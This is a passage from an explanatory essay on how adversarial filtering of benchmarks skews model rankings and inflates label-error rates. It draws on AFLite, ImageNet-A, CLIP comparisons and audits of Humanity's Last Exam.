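Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this by changing only the reference model. They took 18 pretrained language models, ranging from a tiny one trained on only a million words to several versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that was among the strongest models of the time. They used each model in turn as the reference for AFLite on four datasets whose builders had not used a model to make them harder. These were SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

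AFLite normally trains its small classifiers on the same examples that it filters. Phang and colleagues wanted to filter only the evaluation data, so they trained the classifiers only on training examples. They kept AFLite's 75% threshold but did not cap deletions. With most reference models, the first pass removed more than half of the evaluation set.

They then scored all 18 models on every filtered set. For each model, they trained the copy that supplied the embeddings on only a small part of the data (10% for SNLI and MNLI), and separately trained the copy they scored on nearly all of it. The two copies shared only a pretrained starting point. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filter runs.

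Stronger references gave lower scores on all four datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI set. After filtering against the strongest reference, a DeBERTa model that scored 90.8% on the unfiltered set, no model scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. The number of surviving MNLI and SNLI examples did not shrink steadily as the references got stronger, so the remaining examples were harder, not just fewer. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

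The weakest models were an exception, and did slightly better as the references got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, such as predicting that one sentence follows from another when they share many words. A filter built on a weak model keeps the examples that break these rules, and weak models do worse than guessing on them. A strong reference gets some of those examples right, so its filter removes them.

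The models' rankings changed with the reference model used to filter the test set. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong reference models scrambled the order. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order differed from one reference model to the next.

### Noise or bias?

Phang and colleagues suggest a fairly benign cause for the scrambling. As the reference gets stronger, more of the surviving examples are ones that no model can solve, so every model's accuracy approaches chance and their order becomes random. On the hardest MNLI and SNLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%. If their scores were spread evenly over those 10 points, neighboring models would be about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 examples survive, sampling error on a score near 40% is about 3 points either way, so many neighbors would swap places on a fresh sample.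 Some would swap even without a filter, since the top four models on the full MNLI set are within 0.6 points of each other.

This explanation probably accounts for much of the disorder, but not for what happened when a model was tested on a set filtered against its own pretrained base. Its rank never improved on any of the four datasets, and it usually fell several places unless the model was already at or near the bottom. Chance alone would have moved some models up, particularly those in the lower half of the table.

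I think this is the most important result in the paper, because the scored model was a different trained network from the reference. A penalty that carries over from one copy to another will also affect other models fine-tuned from the same base, and a leaderboard can include dozens of them.

The same thing seems to happen on adversarially collected sets, although the evidence is thinner. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. About half of the models scored at chance on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3, nearly all of them except the largest DeBERTas scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model that the example writers had been trying to fool in those rounds, scored markedly lower. RoBERTa-Large, which gets 89.6% on MNLI, would therefore rank below random guessing on those two rounds.

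They also used AdversarialQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions with three parts, each written against a different model. Every part was harder for all models, parts written against stronger reference models were harder still, and the reference models' accuracy fell somewhat more than that of the rest. Phang and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from either dataset, because only two of the reference models (BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large) were among the 18 they tested. Most of the 18 are encoders like BERT, which process text but don't generate it, and models like GPT-3 weren't included.

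### Do the failures transfer?

The fairness of a ranking depends on transfer, the extent to which other models also fail on examples chosen because the reference model fails on them. If every other model failed on these examples equally often, none would gain from being unlike the reference model.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that ImageNet-A images transferred to every kind of model they tried, including vision transformers, which work differently from a ResNet. They contrast this with pixel perturbations, which mostly fool only models from the same family as the one used to compute them. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Perturbations computed on transformers lowered ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those computed on ResNets lowered transformers' accuracy by at most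 0.6 points, but both kinds of network did badly on ImageNet-A.

The results for language models are less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues cite *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), a dataset on which GPT-1 solved some of the examples that BERT missed. Each question gives two ways of doing an everyday task, and the model must pick the one that would work. One question is whether to separate an egg yolk by squeezing a water bottle before or after pressing it against the yolk. Bisk and colleagues filtered the questions with AFLite, using embeddings from BERT-Large.

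| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on the PIQA test set |
|---|---|---|
| *Random guessing* | | *50.0%* |
| BERT-Large (the reference) | 340 million | 66.8% |
| GPT | 124 million | 69.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 77.1% |

People scored 94.9% on the validation questions. BERT generally beats the first version of GPT on other benchmarks, but BERT comes last on this set. Bisk and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since they built the set to be hard for BERT.

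I think they're probably right, but another possible reason is that BERT was undertrained. They say that fine-tuning was often unstable and that BERT in particular sometimes ended up near chance, though they reported the best configuration they found for each model. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain why BERT trailed GPT, because the 2.4-point gap on about 3,000 test questions is about twice its standard error, and the gap on the validation set was 3.8 points. Scores on the questions before filtering would show how much the filter lowered BERT's accuracy.

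RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but scored 10 points higher. RoBERTa is a better model in general, so the filtering may still have lowered its score. But a similar design is clearly not enough to bring a model's score down to the reference model's level.

### Vision transformers and ResNets

A biased ranking would matter most on ImageNet-A, because researchers have used it to argue that one family of image models is more robust than another. The set was filtered against a ResNet, and ResNets often come out as the less robust family.

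A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A ResNet passes small filters over the image. Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeiT, a transformer trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images). Its augmentations include Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another.

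| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | 6.6% |
| DeiT-tiny | 7.25% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

DeiT-small beats the plain ResNet-50 by 17 points on the filtered set. Much of that gap comes from the plain ResNet-50's older training recipe and lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, not from which model did the filtering. On the steep part of the curve, a small difference in ordinary accuracy goes with a large difference in filtered accuracy. Res2Net-50, a convolutional network with about as many parameters as DeiT-small, trails it by only 4.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Mixup alone raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points and that DeiT used it, so Mixup might account for most of the remaining gap.

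This doesn't rule out a filter effect. Res2Net is built on a ResNet backbone, so the filter may penalize it to some extent, in which case part of the 4.5-point gap is also unfair.

Other convolutional networks are a better check. If the filter penalized ResNets in particular, these networks should score higher than a ResNet-50 with similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 score almost the same as the freshly trained ResNet-50. VGG-16, which is weaker on ordinary ImageNet, scores about half a point higher, so the filter may penalize ResNets slightly. All of these scores are so close to zero that a larger penalty would be hard to detect.

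The ImageNet-21K row suggests that training data matters more than design. That network has the same architecture as the reference, but it first learned from about 14 million images instead of 1.3 million, and it scores five times as high as the plain version. More data isn't always enough, since a ResNet-50 first trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, scored only 1.56%.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the two families. They took transformers and ResNets of many sizes, pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M (a Google collection of 300 million images), and trained them all further on ImageNet. They then tested the models on ImageNet-A and, as a rough control for the filter, on two sets built without a ResNet filter. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to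 ordinary images.

Transformers followed much the same pattern on all three test sets, losing to ResNets when pretraining data was scarce and overtaking them when it was plentiful. On ImageNet-A, they pulled ahead only with JFT-300M, the largest pretraining dataset. If the filter had given transformers a big advantage, they should have overtaken ResNets with less pretraining data on ImageNet-A than on the other two, and there is no sign that they did. Bhojanapalli and colleagues still advise treating their ImageNet-A result with caution, because the images might be harder for ResNets "by design".

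Their advice is sound, and the control is rough because blurred photographs and paintings differ from ImageNet-A in much more than the filter. A cleaner control would filter the original downloads with a vision transformer and score both families on the result. If ResNets then led by about as much as they now trail, the filter would explain the gap. None of these comparisons included this control, though Phang and colleagues ran essentially the same one for language.

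### Other differences between the families

Even on a re-filtered set, other differences between models, such as input resolution, could affect their ranking. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) describes modified ResNets that trail DeiT on ImageNet-A with 224-pixel-wide inputs but come much closer at 320 pixels. The researchers suspect that the extra resolution helps because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than those in standard ImageNet images.

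This may be the same as the filter explanation. If ResNet-50 tends to miss small objects, filtering with it will collect images of small objects. A network that handles them better will then do well on ImageNet-A because of a real advantage, but the ranking will still exaggerate how much better it is in general.

The effects of training recipes are just as easy to mistake for those of architecture. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that even the choice of normalization layers had a significant effect on robustness, so it compared DeiT-small with a ResNet-50 trained with exactly the same settings. The tests used damaged image patches, not ImageNet-A. DeiT was more robust to naturally corrupted patches but much less robust to patches designed to fool the model.

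*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. The two performed about equally well on average over several robustness tests. They may still differ on individual tests, but the result gives little reason to expect a large, general advantage for transformers.

### CLIP and ResNet-101

The best-known comparison of this kind involves CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared the best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, about 76%. On seven sets of shifted images, including ImageNet-A, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the usual gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

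The difference on ImageNet-A is very large even for smaller versions of CLIP. Below are the zero-shot scores listed in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024), with two ResNets from Hendrycks and colleagues for comparison. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are transformers that split the image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
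| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 55.9% | 31.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 61.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-18 | about 70% | | 1.15% |
| ResNet-101 | about 77% | | 4.72% |

Both CLIP models are well below ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. In that range, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-A stays close to zero, yet one of the CLIP models gets half of ImageNet-A right. Two things besides the filter contribute to this.

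CLIP is more robust than ordinary classifiers of the same accuracy, even on test sets that weren't filtered against a model. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 68.3% on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts 55.6% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that accuracy, and CLIP scores about 6 points higher. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to CLIP's training data. The number of training examples isn't the cause, since training on a random subset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

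Matching a zero-shot model to an ordinary classifier on ImageNet accuracy doesn't match them on ability. Switching from the zero-shot test to a linear probe raised the best CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while its ImageNet-A accuracy fell by just 1.9 points. Its features were already good enough for 85%, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary classifier at about 85%, which would itself be far up the steep part of the ImageNet-A curve. With the linear probe, CLIP's effective robustness was close to that of the best earlier ImageNet models.

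ResNet-101 is a poor match for CLIP, and would be on any test. On ImageNet-A, it is also closely related to ResNet-50, the model used to filter the images. I don't know how much of the remaining gap comes from CLIP's unusual training data and how much from the filter, and the two are hard to separate even in principle. The filter kept images that a network trained on ImageNet misclassifies, and CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Its errors are therefore less likely to coincide with ResNet-50's, which is a real strength, but one that a filter rewards too much.

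The advantage also depends on which ordinary classifiers CLIP is compared with. In the 2023 comparison with ConvNeXt and transformers, supervised models beat CLIP models on most of the robustness tests, but not on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers attributed this partly to the tests sharing their classes with ImageNet, which the supervised models had trained on.

### A filter that keeps the ranking

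Filtering doesn't have to scramble a leaderboard. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, removed up to two thirds of the questions from three language benchmarks with almost no change in the order of the models. They dropped three kinds of question:

- Easy questions, which seven strong open models from seven organizations all answered correctly with a confidence above 0.8. They kept a random 10% of these.
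- Questions that all seven models answered correctly, again with high confidence, when they saw only the answer options. The researchers took this as a sign that the question had leaked into the training data.
- Near-duplicates, which they found by comparing embeddings. They removed half of each cluster at random.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Share removed | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
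|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 | 1,097 | 68.9% | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43.0% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34.3% | 0.965 |

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair, and equals 1 if both put every pair of models in the same order. Gupta and colleagues ranked 29 models, which makes 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.951 on ARC means about 10 pairs switched order, and a τ of 0.978 on MMLU means about 4 or 5 did.

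Scores fell a lot on the smaller test. On ARC, Qwen2-72B, the best model in the paper's main table, dropped from 93.9% to 83.0%, and Gemma-7B from 73.8% to 53.1%. The gap between them grew from 20 points to 30, so the smaller test separates the models better.

Adversarial filters delete a question when the reference model gets it right, even if its rivals got it wrong, which erases the rivals' mistakes. Gupta and colleagues delete an easy question only if all seven models got it right, so each of the seven loses the same number of correct answers and their order can't change. The losses are less equal for models outside the seven, and for the other two kinds of deletion. The scores above imply that Qwen2-72B, one of the seven, had answered about 99% of the deleted ARC questions correctly, compared with about 83% for Gemma-7B, an outside model.

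There are two reasons not to read too much into the high correlations. The models in Gupta and colleagues' main table score from 51.7% to 84.1% on MMLU, and a ranking of models that far apart will survive almost any reasonable change to the test. Most of Phang and colleagues' models were within a few points of each other. Scores also stayed much further above chance in Gupta and colleagues' study, where the top models still got around 70% on the filtered MMLU, while all the models scored near chance on Phang and colleagues' hardest sets.

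Gupta and colleagues also checked their results against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. After filtering, the correlation between models' accuracy and their Arena scores rose from 0.783 to 0.845 on ARC, barely changed on MMLU (0.764 to 0.776) and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. Random subsets of the same size gave correlations of 0.774 on ARC, 0.767 on MMLU and 0.659 on CommonsenseQA, so only ARC shows a clear benefit.

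The seven models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind the frontier. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the choice of models, but the measured correlations might. If today's strongest models all answer nearly every question on an old benchmark correctly, this filter would leave very few questions, and small samples bring back the noise that Phang and colleagues encountered.

### Using several reference models

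An obvious remedy is to use more than one reference model. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering against a diverse group of models, or weighting examples by which references get them wrong. Whether a group helps depends heavily on how the filter combines the models' results. Suppose the opening example had a third model, C, that also fails 200 of the 1,000 items. C shares 100 failures with each of the other two models, and all three fail together on 70.

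| What the builders keep | Items kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Items that A misses | 200 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Items that A and B both miss | 100 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Items that A or B misses | 300 | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Items that any of the three misses | 370 | 46% | 46% | 46% |

If the test keeps only items that both references fail, both score zero, so it can't rank them against each other, and the outsider C still looks better than either. Humanity's Last Exam uses this kind of rule. Keeping items that either reference misses also treats A and B alike, and it cuts C's lead from 30 points to 23, but C should have no lead. SimpleQA uses this kind of rule with four OpenAI models, so I would be a bit cautious about using SimpleQA to compare OpenAI's models with those of other companies, particularly models close in age to the models used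 for screening.

Only the last rule gives all three models the same score, which is the correct result. It works because every model in the comparison is also a reference. But a model released later will not be a reference, so the builders would have to run the filter again to include it.

Another obstacle is the added computation, since the whole procedure must be run again for each additional reference. Phang and colleagues also saw the filter favor examples on which human annotators disagree, whichever reference they used, so they point out that using a group of references wouldn't prevent this.

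### Leaving the reference out of the comparison

Phang and colleagues mainly advise researchers to test many different models and not to use the reference model to measure how hard the set is. This removes the reference model's score, the most misleading number, from the table. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, o1 was on the screening panel and o3-mini was not. Some of o3-mini's lead exists only because o1 was on the panel, so the two scores are a poor basis for comparing the models.

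Dropping the reference works well when the remaining models all overlap with it to a similar degree, as B and C do in the table's second row, but badly when some of them are closely related to it. Phang and colleagues found the penalty in models that shared only a pretrained base with the reference, so the researcher should at least drop every model fine-tuned from that base. How much further to go is unclear. Leaving out all ResNets would make ImageNet-A useless for the comparison many people want to make with it.

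A more complete fix is to keep a random sample of the deleted items and weight them to represent all the deleted items. Gupta and colleagues already keep 10% of the easy questions, though they don't reweight them. In the opening example where the newer model was actually worse, a 10% sample of the 800 deleted items would contain 80. The reference gets all 80 right and the newer model gets about 68. Counting each sampled item ten times and adding the 200 surviving items recovers the true scores of 80% and 76%.

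With a sample this small, the newer model's estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, nearly as large as the gap it is meant to detect. A sample of 400 would reduce the error to about 1 point, but it would restore half of the examples the builders removed and lose most of the saving from filtering.

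## Wrong and ambiguous labels among the surviving examples

Some labels in a candidate pool are wrong, and filtering against a reference model raises their share. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labeled "husky" and the reference model answers "wolf". The model is right, but its answer doesn't match the label, so it counts as an error and the image goes into the test set. Almost all wrongly labeled images get in this way, whereas correctly labeled images get in only when the model fails.

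### How 2% becomes 17%

Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples includes 20 (2%) with wrong labels. If the reference model is right on 90% of the other 980, it misses 98 of them, and those survive the filter. The 20 mislabeled examples all survive too if the model's answers never match their wrong labels. The filtered set then has 118 examples, 17% of them mislabeled. A model that answered every example correctly would score 98 out of 118, or 83%.

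In general, if a share e of the pool has wrong labels and the reference model is right on a share a of the rest, then

share of survivors with wrong labels = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

With 2% wrong labels in the pool, the result depends heavily on how good the reference model is:

| Reference model's accuracy on correctly labeled examples | Survivors per 1,000 | Wrong labels among survivors | Score of a perfect model |
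|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 216 | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 118 | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | 69 | 29% | 71% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% | 33% |

All four filtered sets contain the same 20 examples with wrong or ambiguous labels. A stronger reference model makes fewer real errors, so its filtered set has fewer well-labeled examples, and the 20 make up a larger share of it.

The assumption that the reference model never matches a wrong label is a little too strong. On a question with two options, a model that is right 90% of the time will pick the wrong option, and so match a wrong label, 10% of the time. The filter then removes 2 of the 20 mislabeled examples, which lowers their share of the surviving examples from 17% to 15.5%. The error is larger when the model has learned the same mistake as the labelers, for example from a web page that both relied on. If the model matched half of the wrong labels, only 10 would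 survive, and a perfect model would score 91%.

Suppose another 40 examples in the pool are ambiguous, with two equally good answers but only one listed in the label. A reference model that picks between the answers at random misses 20 of these on average, so the filtered set has 134 examples: 94 sound, 20 mislabeled and 20 ambiguous. A perfect model gets the 94 sound examples and about half of the ambiguous ones, so it scores about 78%.

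### Annotator agreement after filtering

Phang and colleagues looked for this effect when they filtered the same datasets against 18 models. MNLI and SNLI suit the purpose because five crowd workers labeled each validation example. Both datasets include only examples on which at least three of the five agreed, with the majority answer as the label.

Agreement among the five fell almost steadily as the reference model got stronger. The examples that AFLite removed on its first pass had high agreement whichever model supplied the embeddings. This is expected, because classifiers trained on other examples will rarely predict a mistaken label.

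Low agreement isn't proof of a wrong label, however. Phang and colleagues list three possible causes and say that their data can't distinguish between them:

- *Mislabeling.* The example has a clear answer, and the label is something else. Careful readers would agree with each other and overrule the label.
- *Real ambiguity.* Careful readers would still disagree after thinking about it.
- *Difficulty for careless readers.* The label is right, but people who read quickly get it wrong. Careful readers would agree with the label.

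Only the last kind belongs in a test that scores models by accuracy. The causes also overlap, because a majority of five people is a noisy way to choose a label. If 90% of readers would give one answer and 10% another, the majority of five picks the less common answer less than 1% of the time. This rises to 16% if readers split 70–30 and 32% if they split 60–40. A question that careless readers find hard can therefore end up mislabeled, and the label of an ambiguous question depends a lot on which five people saw it.

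Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples instead of discarding them, and testing whether a model can predict how human answers are distributed. A model would then do well by predicting a 60–40 split where people split 60–40. This approach seems right for ambiguous sentences, but it wouldn't help with a physics question whose answer key has the wrong sign.

### Human checks before release

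Builders can also have people check the examples that survive. The graduate students' hand selection for ImageNet-A probably mattered a great deal. If 2% of the original dragonfly photographs had been mislabeled, and all of those had been among the 11% that survived filtering by the two networks, about 18% of the surviving photographs would have had wrong labels.

The students' estimated accuracy of about 90% means that up to 10% of the labels in ImageNet-A could be bad, although some of the students' errors must have come from not recognizing an animal. The best zero-shot encoder scored 92.6%, so no more than about 7% of the labels can be wrong unless that encoder matches some wrong labels.

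In Adversarial NLI, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. If the other half were the writers' mistakes, and each verifier independently misjudged 10% of examples, at least two of three verifiers would repeat a writer's mistake 2.8% of the time, and bad labels would make up about 3% of the final set. The true figure is probably higher, since people tend to misread the same sentences.

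### AdvScore

Verifiers judge examples one at a time. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) instead presents AdvScore, a metric based on the pattern of answers from many people and models. It is meant to separate questions that are hard for models from bad questions.

A low success rate can't show whether a question is ambiguous or just hard. The answer to "What is a capital of Georgia?" could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, while "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but has a definite answer. Similar numbers of people could miss both. But knowledgeable people will do better on the second, while results on the first depend on which Georgia a person thinks of.

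Sung and colleagues measure the difference with item response theory, which test designers use to analyze school exams. The probability that a person or model answers a question correctly is

p = σ( γ(β − θ) )

where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is close to the model that Recht and colleagues used for images, with one addition. The factor γ, called discriminability, measures how much skill matters for this particular question. The ambiguous Georgia question has a γ near zero, so the predicted chance of success is about 50% for everyone.

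AdvScore starts with the margin between a typical skilled person and a typical skilled model, which is the person's p minus the model's. Suppose the person has β = 2, the model has β = −1, and the question has θ = 0. With γ = 1, the person succeeds 88% of the time and the model 27%, a margin of 61 points. With γ = 0, both succeed half of the time and the margin is zero. A question that almost nobody can answer, with θ = 6 and γ = 1, has a margin of less than 2 points because both almost always fail. AdvScore also penalizes a question when highly skilled people disagree about it.

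A wrong answer key should also be detectable in this kind of data, because the most skilled people would match it less often than the others.

Sung and colleagues fitted the model to 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten language models released between 2020 and 2024. They also used AdvScore to motivate the writers of a new question set, AdvQA. Over those years, humans' advantage over the models shrank less on AdvQA than on other adversarial sets. This is encouraging, but the writers were working toward the same metric later used to evaluate their questions.

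The method needs people who can answer the questions. It would work well for ImageNet-A or Adversarial NLI. On a graduate-level exam where only a few specialists can answer each question, nearly all human respondents would fail, and AdvScore would be about as low for a good question as for a broken one.

### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

That makes Humanity's Last Exam both the screened benchmark most exposed to wrong labels and the hardest to check. If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those got past the models, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review. This estimate is rough, because contributors could revise a question and try again, but it means an ordinary rate of human error is enough to cause a serious problem.

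The incentives didn't help keep out wrong labels. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. At the screening stage, a contributor can't tell a mistake in the answer key from a very hard question, because the models' answers are marked wrong in both cases.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question contributors (2026) describe the organizers' own audits of the exam in a *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before release, the organizers recruited students from top American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions. When a student flagged an error, the organizers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organizers looked for common features of the bad questions, such as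 open-ended formats and rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar questions. They then audited a new sample of 200 and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. Because the sample was small, the estimate could be off by about 5 points either way.

After release, they also paid the public to report errors.

FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI systems for science, reached a much higher figure for biology and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to check the answers against published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading and released a smaller, vetted version of the questions.

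The organizers responded to an outside review of this kind, evidently FutureHouse's, by running their own on biology, chemistry and health questions. They used several reviewers per question and found about 18% in dispute. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed, which they say is close to the outside result. The rule for counting objections therefore explains most of the gap between their 18% and the outside review's 29%.

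There are some good arguments for requiring more than one reviewer to object. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer and the others didn't. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers looked for a source that supported the answer on its own.

Another of their arguments is weaker. Some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments. This keeps the answers off the internet, but it also means that only the contributor can tell whether the answer key is right. Even if such a question is sound, a model's failure on it provides little evidence about anything.

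*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked for physics questions on the exam that take several steps of reasoning. It selected the text-only questions with exact answers, removed those that tested only recall, and reviewed the remaining 99 closely. Of these, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives, and the answer depends on the maximum number of cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

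These researchers weren't trying to estimate the exam's error rate, but their 16% is close to the organizers' 15.4%. Both are also close to the 17% in the worked example, though that is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

### HLE-Verified

The largest audit comes from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several frontier models also tried each question eight times, so the team could see where they disagreed most with the answer key. The team's own experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

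In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labeled "uncertain", because experts disagreed about them or because checking them would take knowledge or references that the team lacked.

The 1,143 figure includes questions whose only flaw is in the explanation, which does not affect scores, so it is not a count of wrong answers. A better count can be worked out from the model scores that Zhai and colleagues report for the text-only questions. In those results, "revised questions" are the ones where the question or the answer changed.

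| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
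| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only exam. This estimate assumes that only the revised questions changed between the two versions, so their share of the exam is the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on those questions. For Gemini 3 Pro this is 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, and the result is the same for four of the other models. Some revisions repaired garbled formulas and notation, the most common flaw in the wording of the computer science questions. When the answer was at fault, it was usually plainly incorrect.

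The label-error calculation assumes that models never match a wrong answer key. Models' scores on the flawed questions before revision suggest that this is a reasonable approximation. They matched the key 8% to 20% of the time, and some of those questions were badly written but had a correct key, which probably raised the rate.

The flawed questions were easier than the rest once they were repaired. GPT-5.2 scores 52.5% on the repaired questions and about 40% on the others, while Grok 4.1 Fast scores about 43% and 24%. The scores on the others are calculated by subtracting the repaired questions from the whole exam. This fits the idea that many of the flawed questions passed the original screening because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard.

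However, the repair process could have produced some of the same pattern. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the key as evidence of an error, and this disagreement is most visible on questions that models can solve. A wrong key on a question that no model can solve would be much harder to notice, and the question would probably have ended up among the uncertain ones. The experts also saw model-written proposals when they chose the repaired answers, which may have shifted some keys toward the answers models tend to give.

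It can be hard to say whether a label is wrong. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects each piece. One question asked what share the target would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because computations on real hardware produce small numerical differences. The corrected answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. A model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong on the original question, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

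### Where label errors cap the score

Bad labels have little effect on the scores of low-accuracy models, which also fail most of the well-labeled examples. The seven models in the table keep the same order after the corrections, except that one tie breaks. The effect of bad labels grows as models improve, because disagreements with them make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

In the worked example, the cap is 83%, and a model's score is its accuracy on the sound examples multiplied by 0.83. A model that scores 75% is therefore right on 90% of the sound examples. If one model scores 73% and the next 78%, the second seems to make about a fifth fewer errors, but its error rate on the sound examples is half as high, at 6% instead of 12%.

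The cap also fits the curved trend that filtering produces. The reference model in the example scores 88.2% on the whole pool, with the 20 mislabeled examples counted as errors. If errors are nested, filtered accuracy rises about 8.5 points for each additional point on the pool. A perfect model reaches only 98% on the pool, so the line stops at 83% filtered accuracy. Label errors therefore take 2 points off a perfect model's score on the pool and 17 points off its score on the filtered set.

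A score far above the cap is suspicious. With 17% of the labels wrong, a model that scored 95% on this set would have to match the wrong label on at least 12% of the questions. The most likely explanations are that it saw the answer key in training or learned the labelers' mistakes. Every developer can see the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and the organizers keep a private set partly to detect this kind of overfitting.

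The cap on the original Humanity's Last Exam is uncertain because audits disagree about how many items are flawed. If a perfect model missed every disputed item, the cap would be about 85% based on the organizers' figure of 15.4%, and about 74% based on the 26% of text questions that Zhai and colleagues changed. The second cap would be perhaps 79% if a perfect model matched the answer key on the flawed items as often as the best of the seven models did. In biology and chemistry, the cap would be about 71% based on FutureHouse's figure of 29%. Differences between models that score above about 70% on the original version are therefore hard to interpret. On SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3%, the cap would be about 97%.

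Correcting the labels raises the cap but can also weaken the filter, as it did with HellaSwag. Some repaired questions in HLE-Verified may be ones that GPT-4o or o1 would have answered correctly during screening. Running those models on the repaired questions would show how many. The organizers of the original exam plan to fix errors and add new questions in a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling, which they want researchers to switch to once models approach the "noise ceiling" of the current one.

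## What happens when the filter is repeated against newer models

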